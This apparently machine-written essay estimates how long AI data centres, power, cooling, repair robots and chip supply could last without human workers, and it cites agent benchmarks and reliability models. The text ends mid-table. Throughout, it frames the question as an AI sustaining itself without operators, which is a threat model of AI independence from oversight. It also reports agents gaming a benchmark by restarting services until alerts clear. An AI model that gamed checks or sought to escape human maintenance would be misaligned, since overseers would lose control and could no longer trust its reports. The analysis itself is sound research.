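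Now suppose there are three independent loops, any one of which can cool the whole building. The probability that all three fail within ten years is 0.632³, or 25%, so the cooling has a 75% chance of surviving. Raising this to 99% would take 11 loops.

Shared failures would limit the benefit of extra loops here too. If 10% of each loop's failures came from a cause that stopped all the loops, such as a contaminated water supply, three loops would have a 72% chance of surviving ten years, and no number of loops could raise that chance above 90%. As accelerators fail, the building also produces less heat, so a loop that is too small for the full data centre may be enough for what remains.

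### How many spares

If a robot or some other machine could change parts, the operators could leave spares behind. The Poisson distribution gives the number they would need. If m failures are expected and they occur independently, the probability of exactly k failures is:

P(k) = m^k × e^(−m) / k!

Adding these probabilities from zero failures up to the number of spares gives the probability that the spares will be enough. With 5 expected failures, 10 spares are enough 98.6% of the time and 11 are enough 99.5% of the time, so 99% confidence requires 11.

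| Expected failures | Spares for 99% confidence | Spares per expected failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 11 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 67 | 1.3 |
| 500 | About 552 | 1.1 |

Spares are easier to plan for when the expected number of failures, m, is large, because the typical deviation from m is only √m, which is 45% of 5 but 4.5% of 500. Keeping 1,000 accelerators running for five and a half years at the 9% rate would mean replacing about 500, and a stock of 550 spares would almost certainly last. Ten pumps with an MTTF of 20 years would have about 5 failures in ten years, but a stock would need more than 10 spares to be almost certain to last.

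A data centre has many kinds of part that rarely fail, and running out of any essential kind can stop it. If there are 100 kinds, each with a 99% chance of having enough spares, Lusser's law gives only a 37% chance that none runs out. To raise that chance to 99%, with 5 expected failures of each kind, the store would need 15 spares of each instead of 11.

These numbers depend on knowing the failure rate. If it is twice as high as expected, 552 spares run out a little over halfway through the planned period. Linked failures also mean that more spares are needed than calculated, and some spares may spoil in storage. Rubber seals, for example, harden with age even when unused.

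### How closely these machines resemble an AI cluster

A modern AI server with eight H100 GPUs draws about 10 kilowatts, 100 times the 100 watts per server that Vishwanath and colleagues assumed. Higher currents and temperatures speed up wear, so the loss rate of the servers on the sea bed probably doesn't apply to GPUs. Meta's GPU figures are a better guide, even though technicians maintained that cluster.

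Cooling differs just as much. The seawater around the Natick vessel stayed cold without maintenance. Hamilton's containers would have needed chilled water from a staffed central plant. Most large AI clusters also depend on pumps and cooling plant, and their accelerators shut down within minutes if these stop. In orbit, heat can leave only by radiation. *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute* (Saxena, 2026) gives the panel area needed to cool one megawatt as about 13,000 square feet (1,200 square metres). Google's design moves heat to its radiators through heat pipes, which have no moving parts. Nvidia's rack for SpaceX uses liquid loops, so its life depends on how long the liquid keeps circulating.

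The network between satellites matters mainly for training. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that satellites would need links of about 10 terabits per second to match a data centre, and existing commercial links carry at most a hundredth of that. They propose a formation of 81 satellites, with neighbours only 100 to 200 metres apart. A prototype link has reached 0.8 terabits per second in each direction in the laboratory. The Vanguard USA reports that Starcloud instead expects to run trained models on individual satellites.

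A cluster that runs separate copies of a trained model is more like the machines that have lasted for years, because its servers can fail one at a time, as they did in the Natick vessel. But the Natick servers always had electricity from the shore, supplied by a grid that people kept running.

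## AI systems as the repairers of software

Voyager 1 recovered from a failed memory chip because engineers on Earth moved its code to other parts of the memory. An AI without human operators would have to notice a problem itself, find the cause, change the code or settings, and check that the change had worked. Companies that run online services call this work site reliability engineering. Researchers now test AI agents (language models that can run commands and act on the results) on it.

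### Tests on live systems

Some of the tests are easier than the real job. In the OpenRCA benchmark, agents look for the cause of a failure in recorded data, so they can't try out a repair. AIOpsLab and ITBench use live systems, but they mostly inject one fault at a time into an application that otherwise works. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent can pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems by restarting programs until the alert clears, even though the defect is still there.

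Clark and colleagues built 90 problems that are closer to real incidents. In each one, a working application serves simulated customers, and the researchers break something, such as a setting, a piece of code, the operating system or a disk. The agent has 30 minutes to submit a diagnosis and repair the system. A language model, which agreed with a human expert in 95 of 100 cases, marks the diagnosis against a checklist, and software checks whether the service has recovered. In half the tests, the researchers also added small, unrelated disturbances every five minutes.

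| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both | Both, with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

The disturbances hurt the agents' performance because they treated the first plausible oddity they found as the cause. Some agents found evidence of the real fault but dismissed it because it did not fit their explanation.

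Thirteen of the problems involve kinds of failure that the older benchmarks lack. Without disturbances, the three better agents both diagnosed and repaired only 15 to 28% of these. In one problem, a disk occasionally returned read errors. In every run, Claude Code and Stratus attributed the failure to the application's error handling and did not check the disk's error records.

The agents also struggled with failures that sustain themselves. In one, a short slowdown makes requests time out, and the software resends each one up to 30 times. The extra requests keep the system overloaded after the slowdown has ended. The agents usually found either the retry settings or the limited computing power, but never worked out that the two together caused the failure.

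Depending on the agent, 22 to 62% of the runs with a wrong diagnosis still ended with a working service, because the agent recognised a familiar symptom or kept trying until something helped. An AI that only needs its service back could accept such repairs, just as operators tolerate bugs that disappear on a restart.

### Sixty faults in an hour

Real operators also have to deal with several faults at once and don't know in advance that anything is broken. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) injected about 60 faults into a running application within an hour. Every two minutes, the agent had up to 110 seconds to read the alerts and act. It earned a third of the credit for each fault by linking it to the right alerts, a third by finding the responsible component, and a third by repairing the fault while it was still active.

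The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. It used fixed rules to group the alerts and called a language model only once per turn. The second-best method scored 33.5 and used no language model. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults.

That repair rate is low partly because of the test's design. Each fault disappeared by itself after 4 to 12 minutes, while the successful repairs typically took about 7 to 13. Tian and colleagues also chose a heavier load than operators normally face, with about six faults active at any time. One agent handled 16.7% of faults from start to finish when a run had five faults, 6.7% when it had ten, and none when it had 60, though the shorter runs also differed in other ways.

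A large AI cluster is less hectic than this. At the per-GPU interruption rate of Meta's Llama 3 job, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 30 minutes. If each repair took an agent an hour, it would have two repairs under way on average.

With the Kimi K2.5 model, four agent methods caused 24 to 50% more disruption for users than doing nothing would have. The same methods reduced disruption with GPT-5.6 Luna. Neither benchmark tested the strongest models available in late 2026, so their scores probably understate what AI can now do.

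### What self-healing data centres leave to people

Data centres already repair many software problems automatically, mostly with fixed rules. *From Detection to Recovery* describes a 504-GPU cluster in which the GPU driver reports faults as numeric codes. For some codes, the cluster's software takes the machine out of use and moves the job to a spare one, while for others it only restarts the job. People handle faults that have no code. The software did not measure the speed of each training step, so operators found slow machines only by noticing that some sessions ran more slowly than others. None of 751 measurements gave consistent warning of the cluster's ten coded GPU failures.

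Faults that spread across layers of a system are especially difficult to resolve. Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure*, distinguish four layers: the hardware, its firmware, the software that diagnoses faults, and the software that assigns jobs and orders repairs. They examined 72,550 repair tickets from four years of one AI platform at a very large operator. In 49% of the tickets, the fault had spread across layers. Tickets took an average of 5.5 days to resolve when they involved one layer and 36.5 days when they involved all four. The paper attributes the difference to harder diagnosis.

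Automatic repairs can also conflict. If a server has two faults, one program may start a fix for the first while another starts an incompatible fix for the second. Kulkarni and colleagues cite a study of hundreds of cloud outages, which found that automated responses caused about 30% of the failures that spread. They found that the tests engineers run before a new platform enters service cover only 20 to 25% of the known routes by which faults spread between components.

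The agents in the SREGym tests failed at a problem of the same kind, in which a faulty disk showed up as an error in the application. An AI that took over from people would therefore face the problems that already take people the longest.

### AI agents at work in AI companies

AI companies use agents for their own engineering, and some publish results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. These are OpenAI's estimates for its own products.

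Success varied widely with the type of work:

| Task | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for the software that serves models | 25% |

An AI that had to keep itself running would depend most on serving code, because that software runs the finished model. But writing new serving code may be harder than keeping existing code working. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that people have to correct.

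METR spent 11 weeks studying AI research inside Anthropic. People remained in control, and most of the benefit came from using AI as an assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Employees who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving and found the pace was about 1.9 times what it was before October 2025. The gap is a reason to treat self-reported gains with caution, although faster work by individuals need not speed up the whole company equally.

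Agents also introduce faults. Clark and colleagues cite a press report that Amazon tightened its controls on code in March 2026 after several outages, including one that AI had caused. They also cite estimates that AI-written code contains 1.7 times as many defects as human-written code, and that 43% of AI-generated changes get through testing and cause problems in production. The survey report behind the 43% figure has a milder headline, that those changes need debugging in production.

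These rates matter less for an AI on unattended hardware, which would need no new features and could leave most of its software alone.

### Errors over many steps

A difficult repair can take hundreds of steps. If every step has to be right and the errors are independent, Lusser's law applies to steps as it does to parts. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time would complete 1,000 steps without an error about 37% of the time (0.999^1000). It would complete 10,000 steps without an error about once in 22,000 attempts.

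METR's measurements offer a way to check this against real agents. METR times skilled people on software tasks and then fits a curve to an agent's success rate, with tasks arranged by how long people need for them. The length at which the agent succeeds half the time is its 50% time horizon. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning a fixed chance of failing for each minute of human work in the task. This is the constant failure rate λ again, with human working time in place of clock time. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is:

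success rate = 2^(−t/h)

Under the constant-hazard model, an agent's horizon at an 80% success rate is 0.32 times its horizon at 50%. An agent with a 16-hour horizon at 50% should therefore have a horizon of about 5.2 hours at 80%. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that horizons at 80% were four to six times shorter than those at 50%, which would give this agent only 2.7 to 4 hours. Real agents fail at short tasks more often than the model predicts.

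In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has one more parameter, *k*:

success rate = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The hazard rate is constant if *k* is 1, rises over time if *k* is above 1, and falls if *k* is below 1. The ageing network links in an earlier example had a *k* of 2, so their hazard rate rose. The analysis gave a *k* of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table shows what these values mean for a 16-hour horizon.

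| Length of task | Constant hazard (*k* = 1) | AI agents (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% | 96% | 88% |
| 1.6 hours | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 160 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

People with the same horizon as an AI system would fail more often at short tasks but succeed far more often at very long ones. Estimates of the horizon at very high success rates are much less certain. Ord notes that METR's curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull curve, yet gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long.

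### Does the hazard really fall?

An agent's hazard curve can fall even if the agent becomes no safer as it works. Suppose that its hazard rate is constant on every task, at 0.5 per hour on half the tasks and 0.05 on the others. The average rate at the start is 0.275. After four hours, the agent has failed at most of the hard tasks, so the tasks still under way are mainly easy ones and their average rate is about 0.11.

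*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success curves like METR's can't distinguish these explanations, but that repeated runs of the same task can help. If each task has a constant hazard rate, the chance that two one-hour runs both succeed equals the chance that one two-hour run succeeds. If the rate falls during the task, the chance that both one-hour runs succeed should be lower than the chance that the two-hour run does.

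Zhao found no model for which the data clearly showed a falling failure rate. For all five leading models in METR's older data, pairs of runs succeeded together more often than a constant rate would predict, which suggests a rising rate. The newer data gave the same result in most versions of the analysis, but not for any leading model when Zhao included only tasks that people had been timed on. A task's difficulty for an AI may also grow faster than the time a person needs, which would produce the same pattern. The preprint has a single author, who relied on AI assistants for much of the mathematics, and its assumptions can't be checked with METR's data. It still removes most of the support for the idea that an agent that survives the first hours of a task is likely to keep going.

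### What a time horizon leaves out

A 16-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an AI can run by itself, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also explains that 1,000 separate one-hour problems are a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Much maintenance is like this. An AI that had kept a cluster running for ten years would have done thousands of short repairs, and a failed repair would matter only if it did lasting damage or the AI could not try again.

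METR warned in May 2026, when it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. Shorter horizons are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a consistent error in the human completion times, as large as the usual difference between people, could change a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured 16 hours could mean anything from 7 to 37. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that doublings are not equally hard. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

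In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the models' abilities are also becoming harder to measure. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did better at coding, where software can check the answer.

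Agents also have shorter time horizons on real work than on METR's tasks. If OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, they should succeed half the time on tasks that take about two hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a commentary on these figures, argues that the horizon at 80% success on OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most real work. Repairing a service falls between the two, because the system is messy but the agent can usually see whether the service has recovered.

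### Checking and voting between steps

An agent can correct its mistakes, but the product law assumes that every wrong step is fatal. Suppose an agent makes an error in one step out of 1,000, and notices and fixes 99% of these errors. Only one step in 100,000 then leaves an uncorrected error, and the agent completes 1,000 steps 99% of the time instead of 37%.

Stratus undoes a repair that does not help and tries another, and Clark and colleagues say this is why it had the highest repair rate. Without disturbances, it averaged 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one.

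If the agent can't check a step directly, several copies of it can do the step and take a majority vote, as von Neumann did with unreliable gates. In the table, the assumed error rate for each copy is 0.1% of steps.

| Method | Chance of completing 1,000 steps | Chance of completing a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 37% | Practically zero |
| Three copies voting | 99.7% | 5% |
| Five copies voting | 99.999% | 99% |
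| Five copies voting, 5% of errors shared by all | 95% | Practically zero |

If the copies make more errors, a flexible vote needs fewer answers than a fixed-size one. The agent can keep collecting answers to a step until one of them leads by a set number of votes. If each answer is wrong 1% of the time and there is only one possible wrong answer, the wrong answer will reach a four-vote lead first about once in 96 million steps. A task of a million steps would then succeed 99% of the time, with an average of about four answers per step. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so long tasks don't need many more answers per step than short ones.

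This calculation assumes that the agent can divide the task into small steps whose answers can be compared, and that the copies make errors independently. The last row of the table shows how much the result depends on independence. If all the copies make the same mistake in one step out of 20,000, adding more votes cannot correct it.

Copies of one model do seem to fail together. METR ran GPT-5 several times on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, close to its 50% horizon. It always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so retrying could have solved at most about two thirds of them. If each attempt had been a fair coin toss, ten attempts would all have failed on only about one task in 1,000. Zhao cites a similar finding for METR's data as a whole, in which all runs of a task had the same result in 83% of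 cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

These figures describe whole tasks, and copies may share fewer errors on small steps. Different models might also catch more of each other's errors than copies of one model would, although programmers who worked separately on the missile interceptor program still made some of the same mistakes. A check that does not rely on a model's judgement is safer. For example, a program can test whether customers' requests succeed after a repair.

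A majority vote would not have identified the faulty disk in the SREGym tests, because every run of both agents blamed the application. Reading the disk's error records would have revealed the cause. Software could then have moved the data elsewhere, but replacing the disk would have required a technician or a robot.

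## Replacing hardware: robots, power and chip supply

An AI that traces a failure to a dead disk still has to remove the disk from the server. It also needs a new disk to install, and electricity and cooling in the meantime. If everyone stopped work at once, these supplies would run out at very different times.

| What people supply | When a typical data centre would stop without it | Basis for the estimate |
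|---|---|---|
| Grid power | Hours to a few days | Past blackouts and fuel handling at power plants |
| Diesel for backup generators | One to three days later at full load | Usual size of the tanks |
| Cooling | Days if it evaporates mains water, months to years if not | Water use and maintenance needs |
| Replacement parts | Years | GPU failure rates in Meta's training jobs |
| New chips | Perhaps one or two decades | Guesses about when today's chips wear out |

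All these times are rough estimates, because nobody has ever left a working grid or a large data centre unattended to see how long it keeps running. Each row also assumes that the AI has solved the problems in the rows above it.

### How people keep a grid running

A power grid stores very little energy, so generators have to produce as much as customers use at every moment. If they produce too little, they slow down, and the frequency of the alternating current falls below normal, which is 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America. Automatic controls correct small imbalances within seconds.

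People in control rooms work on longer timescales, starting and stopping power plants from hour to hour as demand changes and shifting production between plants so that no line carries too much. They also keep enough margin for the grid to survive the loss of any one line or generator. After such a loss they usually have about half an hour to restore the margin, because a second failure could overload the remaining lines.

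The grid's protective devices act without technicians. Hackaday's *When The Grid Goes Dark* (2017) describes reclosers, which automatically restore power after a brief fault. After a lasting fault, a larger breaker opens and stays open until technicians clear the fault and close the breaker by hand. Somebody also has to replace blown fuses. Without technicians, each lasting fault would therefore permanently disconnect another part of the grid.

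Protective devices can also bring down a grid. During a winter storm in February 2021, Texas could not generate enough power to meet demand. According to *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* (Crump, 2022), the grid's frequency fell below 59.4 hertz before operators could disconnect enough customers, and it stayed there for a little over four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine, many power plants would have disconnected themselves to avoid damage, and the whole grid would probably have collapsed.

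The North American blackout of August 2003 comes closest to a test of a grid without operators. A power plant in Ohio went offline early in the afternoon, and soon after 3 p.m. a high-voltage line sagged into a tree. The alarm software at the local utility, FirstEnergy, had stopped working, so its control room operators did not know they had to act. More lines failed over the next hour. Shortly after 4 p.m. the failures spread through much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario within minutes. Hackaday's *The 2003 Northeast Blackout and the Harsh Lessons of Grid Failures* (2023) calls the events that started the blackout "rather mundane". On a mild day with low demand, the same grid might have lasted much longer.

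How long the power would stay on also depends on how long each plant can run without people and how many plants must fail before the grid does (The Straight Dope, *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails*). The bunkers that feed a coal plant's boilers often hold less than a day's fuel, and workers must keep refilling them from the coal yard. Gas plants can run as long as the pipelines keep their pressure. National Geographic likewise expects the US grid to stop quickly once nobody performs routine tasks.

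An AI that controlled the grid's software could do much of the control room's work. It could also disconnect most customers, which would leave spare capacity on the lines and make the fuel last longer. But it couldn't fill a coal bunker or change a fuse without machines. Restarting a collapsed grid would be harder still, because most power plants need outside electricity to start and the crews have to coordinate. *The consequences of large scale blackouts* notes that telecommunications depend entirely on a stable power supply, so the network that an AI would use to direct the restart could also be down.

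### Power without the grid

When the grid fails, a data centre runs on batteries for a few minutes while its diesel generators start. An AI that needed only some of its servers could make the diesel last much longer than the usual one to three days. For example, a site with 20 generators, each with its own 48-hour tank, could run for 40 days by using them one at a time, if one generator could supply all the servers that stay on.

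A nuclear plant holds enough fuel for much longer than that, but most reactors shut down automatically when they lose their grid connection. The Bruce station in Ontario was an exception in 2003. According to Hackaday, it disconnected itself from the grid and kept its reactors at 60% power by letting steam bypass the turbines. But Bruce had operators, and its type of reactor needs fresh fuel almost every day, which people load using remotely controlled machines.

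Hydroelectric plants are easier to leave unattended because the river supplies their energy, and many small plants already run with nobody on site. But debris would gradually block the water intake screens, and the turbines would eventually need new bearings and seals.

Solar panels need the least maintenance. They lose around half a percent of their output each year, but the batteries usually last only 10 to 15 years, as do the inverters that convert the panels' direct current to alternating current. Ordinary rooftop systems shut themselves off when the grid fails, to protect people working on the lines, so they would need rewiring to run without it. According to National Geographic, a well-designed microgrid (a small local network with its own generation, storage and automatic controls) should keep supplying power with little human help.

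| Source | What it needs from people | Rough time without them (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Large grid | Balancing, fuel handling and line repairs | Hours to a few days |
| Nuclear plant | Supervision, refuelling and somewhere to send its power | Minutes after losing the grid for most reactors, perhaps days or weeks otherwise |
| Hydroelectric plant | Clearing debris and servicing turbines | Weeks to months, possibly longer |
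| Solar panels with batteries | New batteries and inverters | About 10 to 15 years |

Solar power takes up a lot of room. A server with eight H100 GPUs draws 10 kilowatts, or 240 kilowatt-hours a day. If the panels produce 20% of their rated power on average, the server needs 50 kilowatts of panels, which cover about 250 square metres. It also needs 160 kilowatt-hours of batteries to get through a 16-hour winter night. Cooling and cloudy weeks add to both figures. For 100,000 GPUs, the panels alone would cover more than three square kilometres.

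Grid failure would therefore stop nearly all of today's large clusters within days, but it would not stop an AI that could run on a few servers if the AI or its owners had already built an independent power supply.

### Water, filters and pumps

Many data centres shed heat by evaporating water. Each kilogram that evaporates carries away about 2.4 megajoules, so a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that draws 125 megawatts would evaporate 52 kilograms a second, or 4,500 tonnes a day. The water company's pumps and treatment works supply this water. If they stopped, the cluster could run at full power only until its own tanks were empty.

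Other sites use dry coolers, which blow air over pipes as a car radiator does. These need no water supply, but dust clogs them, coolant leaks, and fans and pumps wear out. *How to Integrate Digital Twin and Virtual Reality in Robotics Systems?* (2023) cites an estimate that regular preventive maintenance can prevent 30 to 40% of outages caused by infrastructure hardware failures. By that estimate, a site that stopped this maintenance would have 1.4 to 1.7 times as many of these outages, at least at first, and the number would probably keep rising as worn parts accumulated.

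An AI could delay the problem by switching off most of its servers, since a cooling plant built for 125 megawatts has plenty of spare capacity with a 5-megawatt load.

### Robots that reseat, clean and swap

A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would lose between 8 and 25 a day at the rates in Meta's training jobs, which were 3 to 9% of GPUs a year. A few slow robots could keep up with that if they were able to make the replacements. Few people do this work now. Information Age's *Meta’s robots threaten data centre jobs* cites an analysis that AI data centres typically employ between 15 and 300 workers.

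Network links show what the work involves. In Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, Microsoft researchers describe how technicians repair a link that fails or keeps dropping out:

1. They reseat the transceiver, the plug-in device that converts electrical signals to light and back. This means pulling it out, waiting a few seconds and pushing it in again, which restarts it and can restore a poor electrical contact.
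2. If the link fails again, they clean the transceiver and the end of the optical cable. A cable can contain eight or more fibres, and they have to inspect each one.
3. They replace the transceiver and eventually the cable, which usually means laying new fibre along the racks.
4. If nothing else has worked, they replace the network card or switch.

Technicians do most network repairs by hand, and a repair usually takes days, or hours if it is urgent. Microsoft built a robot arm that handles transceivers and a second robot that cleans them. Together they can unplug, clean and replace a transceiver in a few minutes. The cleaning robot inspects eight fibres in under 30 seconds, faster than a trained person, and signals for human help when it can't confirm that a fibre is clean. Neither robot lays new fibre.

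*Robust Optical Transceiver Manipulation in Cluttered Cable Environments*, by Sarantopoulos, Liu and colleagues, describes a robot that reseats optical transceivers. It photographs the cables, builds a three-dimensional model of them and plans a path for its gripper, which can push some of them aside. In 1,000 simulated scenes, the planning software reached the transceiver 92.6% of the time. The complete robot reseated the transceiver in 25 of 30 real trials (83.3%). With so few trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65 to 94%.

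A second attempt would raise an 83.3% success rate to 97% if the two attempts were independent. But most failures happened at the edges of the switch, where the cables are densest, so retrying the same port would probably help less. The tests also used a single row of cables, and many real racks are more crowded. A former data-centre reliability engineer at Google said in an online discussion that reseating optical cables reliably is very hard for a robot, which fits these results.

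### Meta's trials

By 2026 Meta was testing robots in working data centres, though it had not commented publicly on the trials. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), relaying a report by WIRED, says that two-armed robots have practised swapping network cables in Iowa since June 2025. They are slower than people and work under supervision. Other robots reseat components at a site in Ohio. One Meta worker's guess is that a successful cable-swapping robot could take over up to 80% of the work in some jobs.

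| Task | What robots did in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|
| Finding leaks, heat and faulty cooling | Robot dogs patrolled some sites and alerted technicians |
| Pressing a power button | A simple remote-controlled device did this at some Meta sites |
| Moving racks and counting stock | Wheeled robots did this at several Meta sites |
| Reseating components and swapping cables | Meta ran supervised trials |
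| Replacing drives and other server parts | Startups were developing commercial robots |
| Cabling Nvidia's GB300 systems | Meta acknowledged internally that its robots could not do it |
| Laying fibre and repairing pumps or electrical equipment | People did this |

*Data centers are turning to $200,000 robot dogs to guard the facilities* (Jacobs) describes robot dogs used as guards, and Fortune (2026) adds that customers also want them for mapping sites and monitoring construction. Even in a simple job like counting stock, Meta's robots can get stuck on corners and cables, and their cameras can't tell a green light from a red one. *Meta prova i robot nei data center* (Bai, 2026) reports that robots in earlier industry trials sometimes crushed the servers they were supposed to service. Meanwhile, Meta trains thousands of electricians, mechanics and plumbers a year.

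A sufficiently capable AI could take over some of the human work in these trials, such as watching a camera feed and correcting the robot's movements. But it couldn't give the robot a colour camera or a thinner gripper unless another robot could fit them. Operators could also redesign the building. Hong and colleagues expect that fully automatic data centres would no longer need space for people, and Bai quotes a chip company's robotics specialist as saying that customers want to run theirs hot and in the dark. In 2024, Hong and colleagues considered a data centre that does all its own repairs "many years away".

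### When the repairer breaks something

A person who moves one cable can disturb its neighbours and cause new faults, and so can a robot. Let s be the chance that an attempt fixes the fault and d the average number of new faults it causes. Each successful repair takes 1/s attempts on average and so brings d/s new faults with it. The total number of repairs grows by the factor:

1 / (1 − d/s)

If s is 83% and d is 5%, the robot's mistakes add about 6% to its work. If d is 42%, they double its work. If d exceeds 83%, the robot breaks things faster than it fixes them. A clumsy robot can therefore maintain a cluster if its mistakes are much rarer than its successes and damage only parts it can replace.

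Robots need maintenance too. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) describes data centres in space that rely on robots for routine repairs. Its conservative budget for each megawatt is 323 to 349 standard replacement jobs a year, about one a day, and 2.9 to 4 tonnes of new hardware. The critical robots have to be available about 99.95% of the time, which allows about 4.4 hours a year without a working robot.

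If each robot is out of action 5% of the time and any one robot can do the work, two independent robots give an availability of 99.75% and three give 99.99%. Three would be enough, as long as they could repair each other and did not share a defect. For this reason, the design includes robots with different controllers and visiting vehicles that can replace broken robots. The robots can do the work of technicians, but everything they install still has to come from factories on Earth. At 125 megawatts, the same budget would amount to 360 to 500 tonnes of new hardware a year.

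### Where an accelerator comes from

Nvidia designs the H100 but doesn't make it. TSMC in Taiwan produces the processor chip and mounts it next to its memory on a thin piece of silicon that carries the wiring between them. The memory first came from SK Hynix in South Korea, which stacks eight memory chips and connects them through tiny vertical holes. The finished assembly sits on a small board. Boards of this kind contain an insulating film that comes almost entirely from Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company.

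TSMC makes the processor chip by projecting patterns onto a silicon wafer with extreme ultraviolet light and building up the circuit layer by layer, in more than a thousand steps. Only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that can project patterns with this light. In each machine, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, turning them into a hot plasma that emits the light. Mirrors from the German company Zeiss direct the light onto the wafer. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts.

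Most advanced wafers come from two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and Sumco. They grow crystals from molten silicon in crucibles of very pure quartz, and much of that quartz comes from mines around one small town, Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Japanese companies also make most of the light-sensitive coatings that TSMC and its competitors use.

The chip supply chain resembles a series system, because a missing coating or gas can stop production just as a missing lithography machine can. Stocks of materials act as spares, but most would last for months at best. A wafer takes about three months to go through the factory.

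### What the manuals leave out

The leading chip factories are among the most automated in the world. Vehicles on ceiling rails carry sealed boxes of wafers between machines, software routes each box, and people rarely touch a wafer. But TSMC still employs more than 80,000 people, many of whom adjust the process, track down defects and service the machines. ASML and other suppliers also station engineers at customers' factories because the customers can't maintain the machines alone.

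Some of what these engineers know has never been written down. TSMC postponed the start of production at its Arizona factory from 2024 to 2025, saying it could not find enough workers there with the skills to install the equipment, and brought in experienced technicians from Taiwan. Under Intel's "Copy Exactly" policy, a new factory reproduces an existing one down to small details, because engineers can't be sure which details affect the chips.

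Other technologies also depend on this kind of tacit knowledge. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories trying to build a new type of gas laser. No laboratory succeeded from written instructions alone. The successful ones had personal contact with people who had already built the laser, but even with such contact, attempts sometimes failed.

An AI could recover some of this tacit knowledge from machine logs and video, and rediscover more of it by experiment. If it had to run 20 complete batches of wafers one after another, at three months each, before its chips worked, the experiments would take five years. Engineers shorten the process by testing a few steps at a time, and an AI could do the same. The need for tacit knowledge is therefore better evidence that restarting chip production would be slow than that it would be impossible.

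The AI might also settle for a simpler way of making chips. A beam of electrons can draw very fine patterns without ASML's light source or mirrors, but it is slow. The time needed for one layer is:

time = charge per area × area / beam current

An electron beam carrying 10 nanoamperes would take about 24 days to pattern one layer on a wafer 30 centimetres across, assuming the coating needs 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre and the pattern covers 30% of the wafer (212 square centimetres). An ASML machine can expose more than 150 wafers an hour, and matching that rate would take nearly 90,000 such beams. Machines with many parallel beams narrow the gap, and an AI without competitors could accept low output. It would still need pure silicon, coatings, and machines to etch the wafers and deposit each layer.

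### The missing one percent

Closure is the share of its own parts that a production system can make. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, a 1980 NASA study, describes a 100-tonne factory that would land on the Moon, run on sunlight and build a copy of itself from lunar soil in about a year. The study group thought that 90 to 96% closure was achievable. Earth would supply the rest, which the group called "vitamin parts". These were light items that are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

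Closure also depends on quantity and speed. A factory may make every kind of part but not enough of each, or make them too slowly to replace parts as they wear out.

A 100-tonne factory that copies itself once a year but can't make its one tonne of chips would have 99% closure by mass. Each copy would still need a tonne of chips from outside.

| Factories after | Full closure | 99% closure, 10 tonnes of chips arrive each year | 99% closure, 10 tonnes in stock and no deliveries |
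|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 32 | 32 | 11 |
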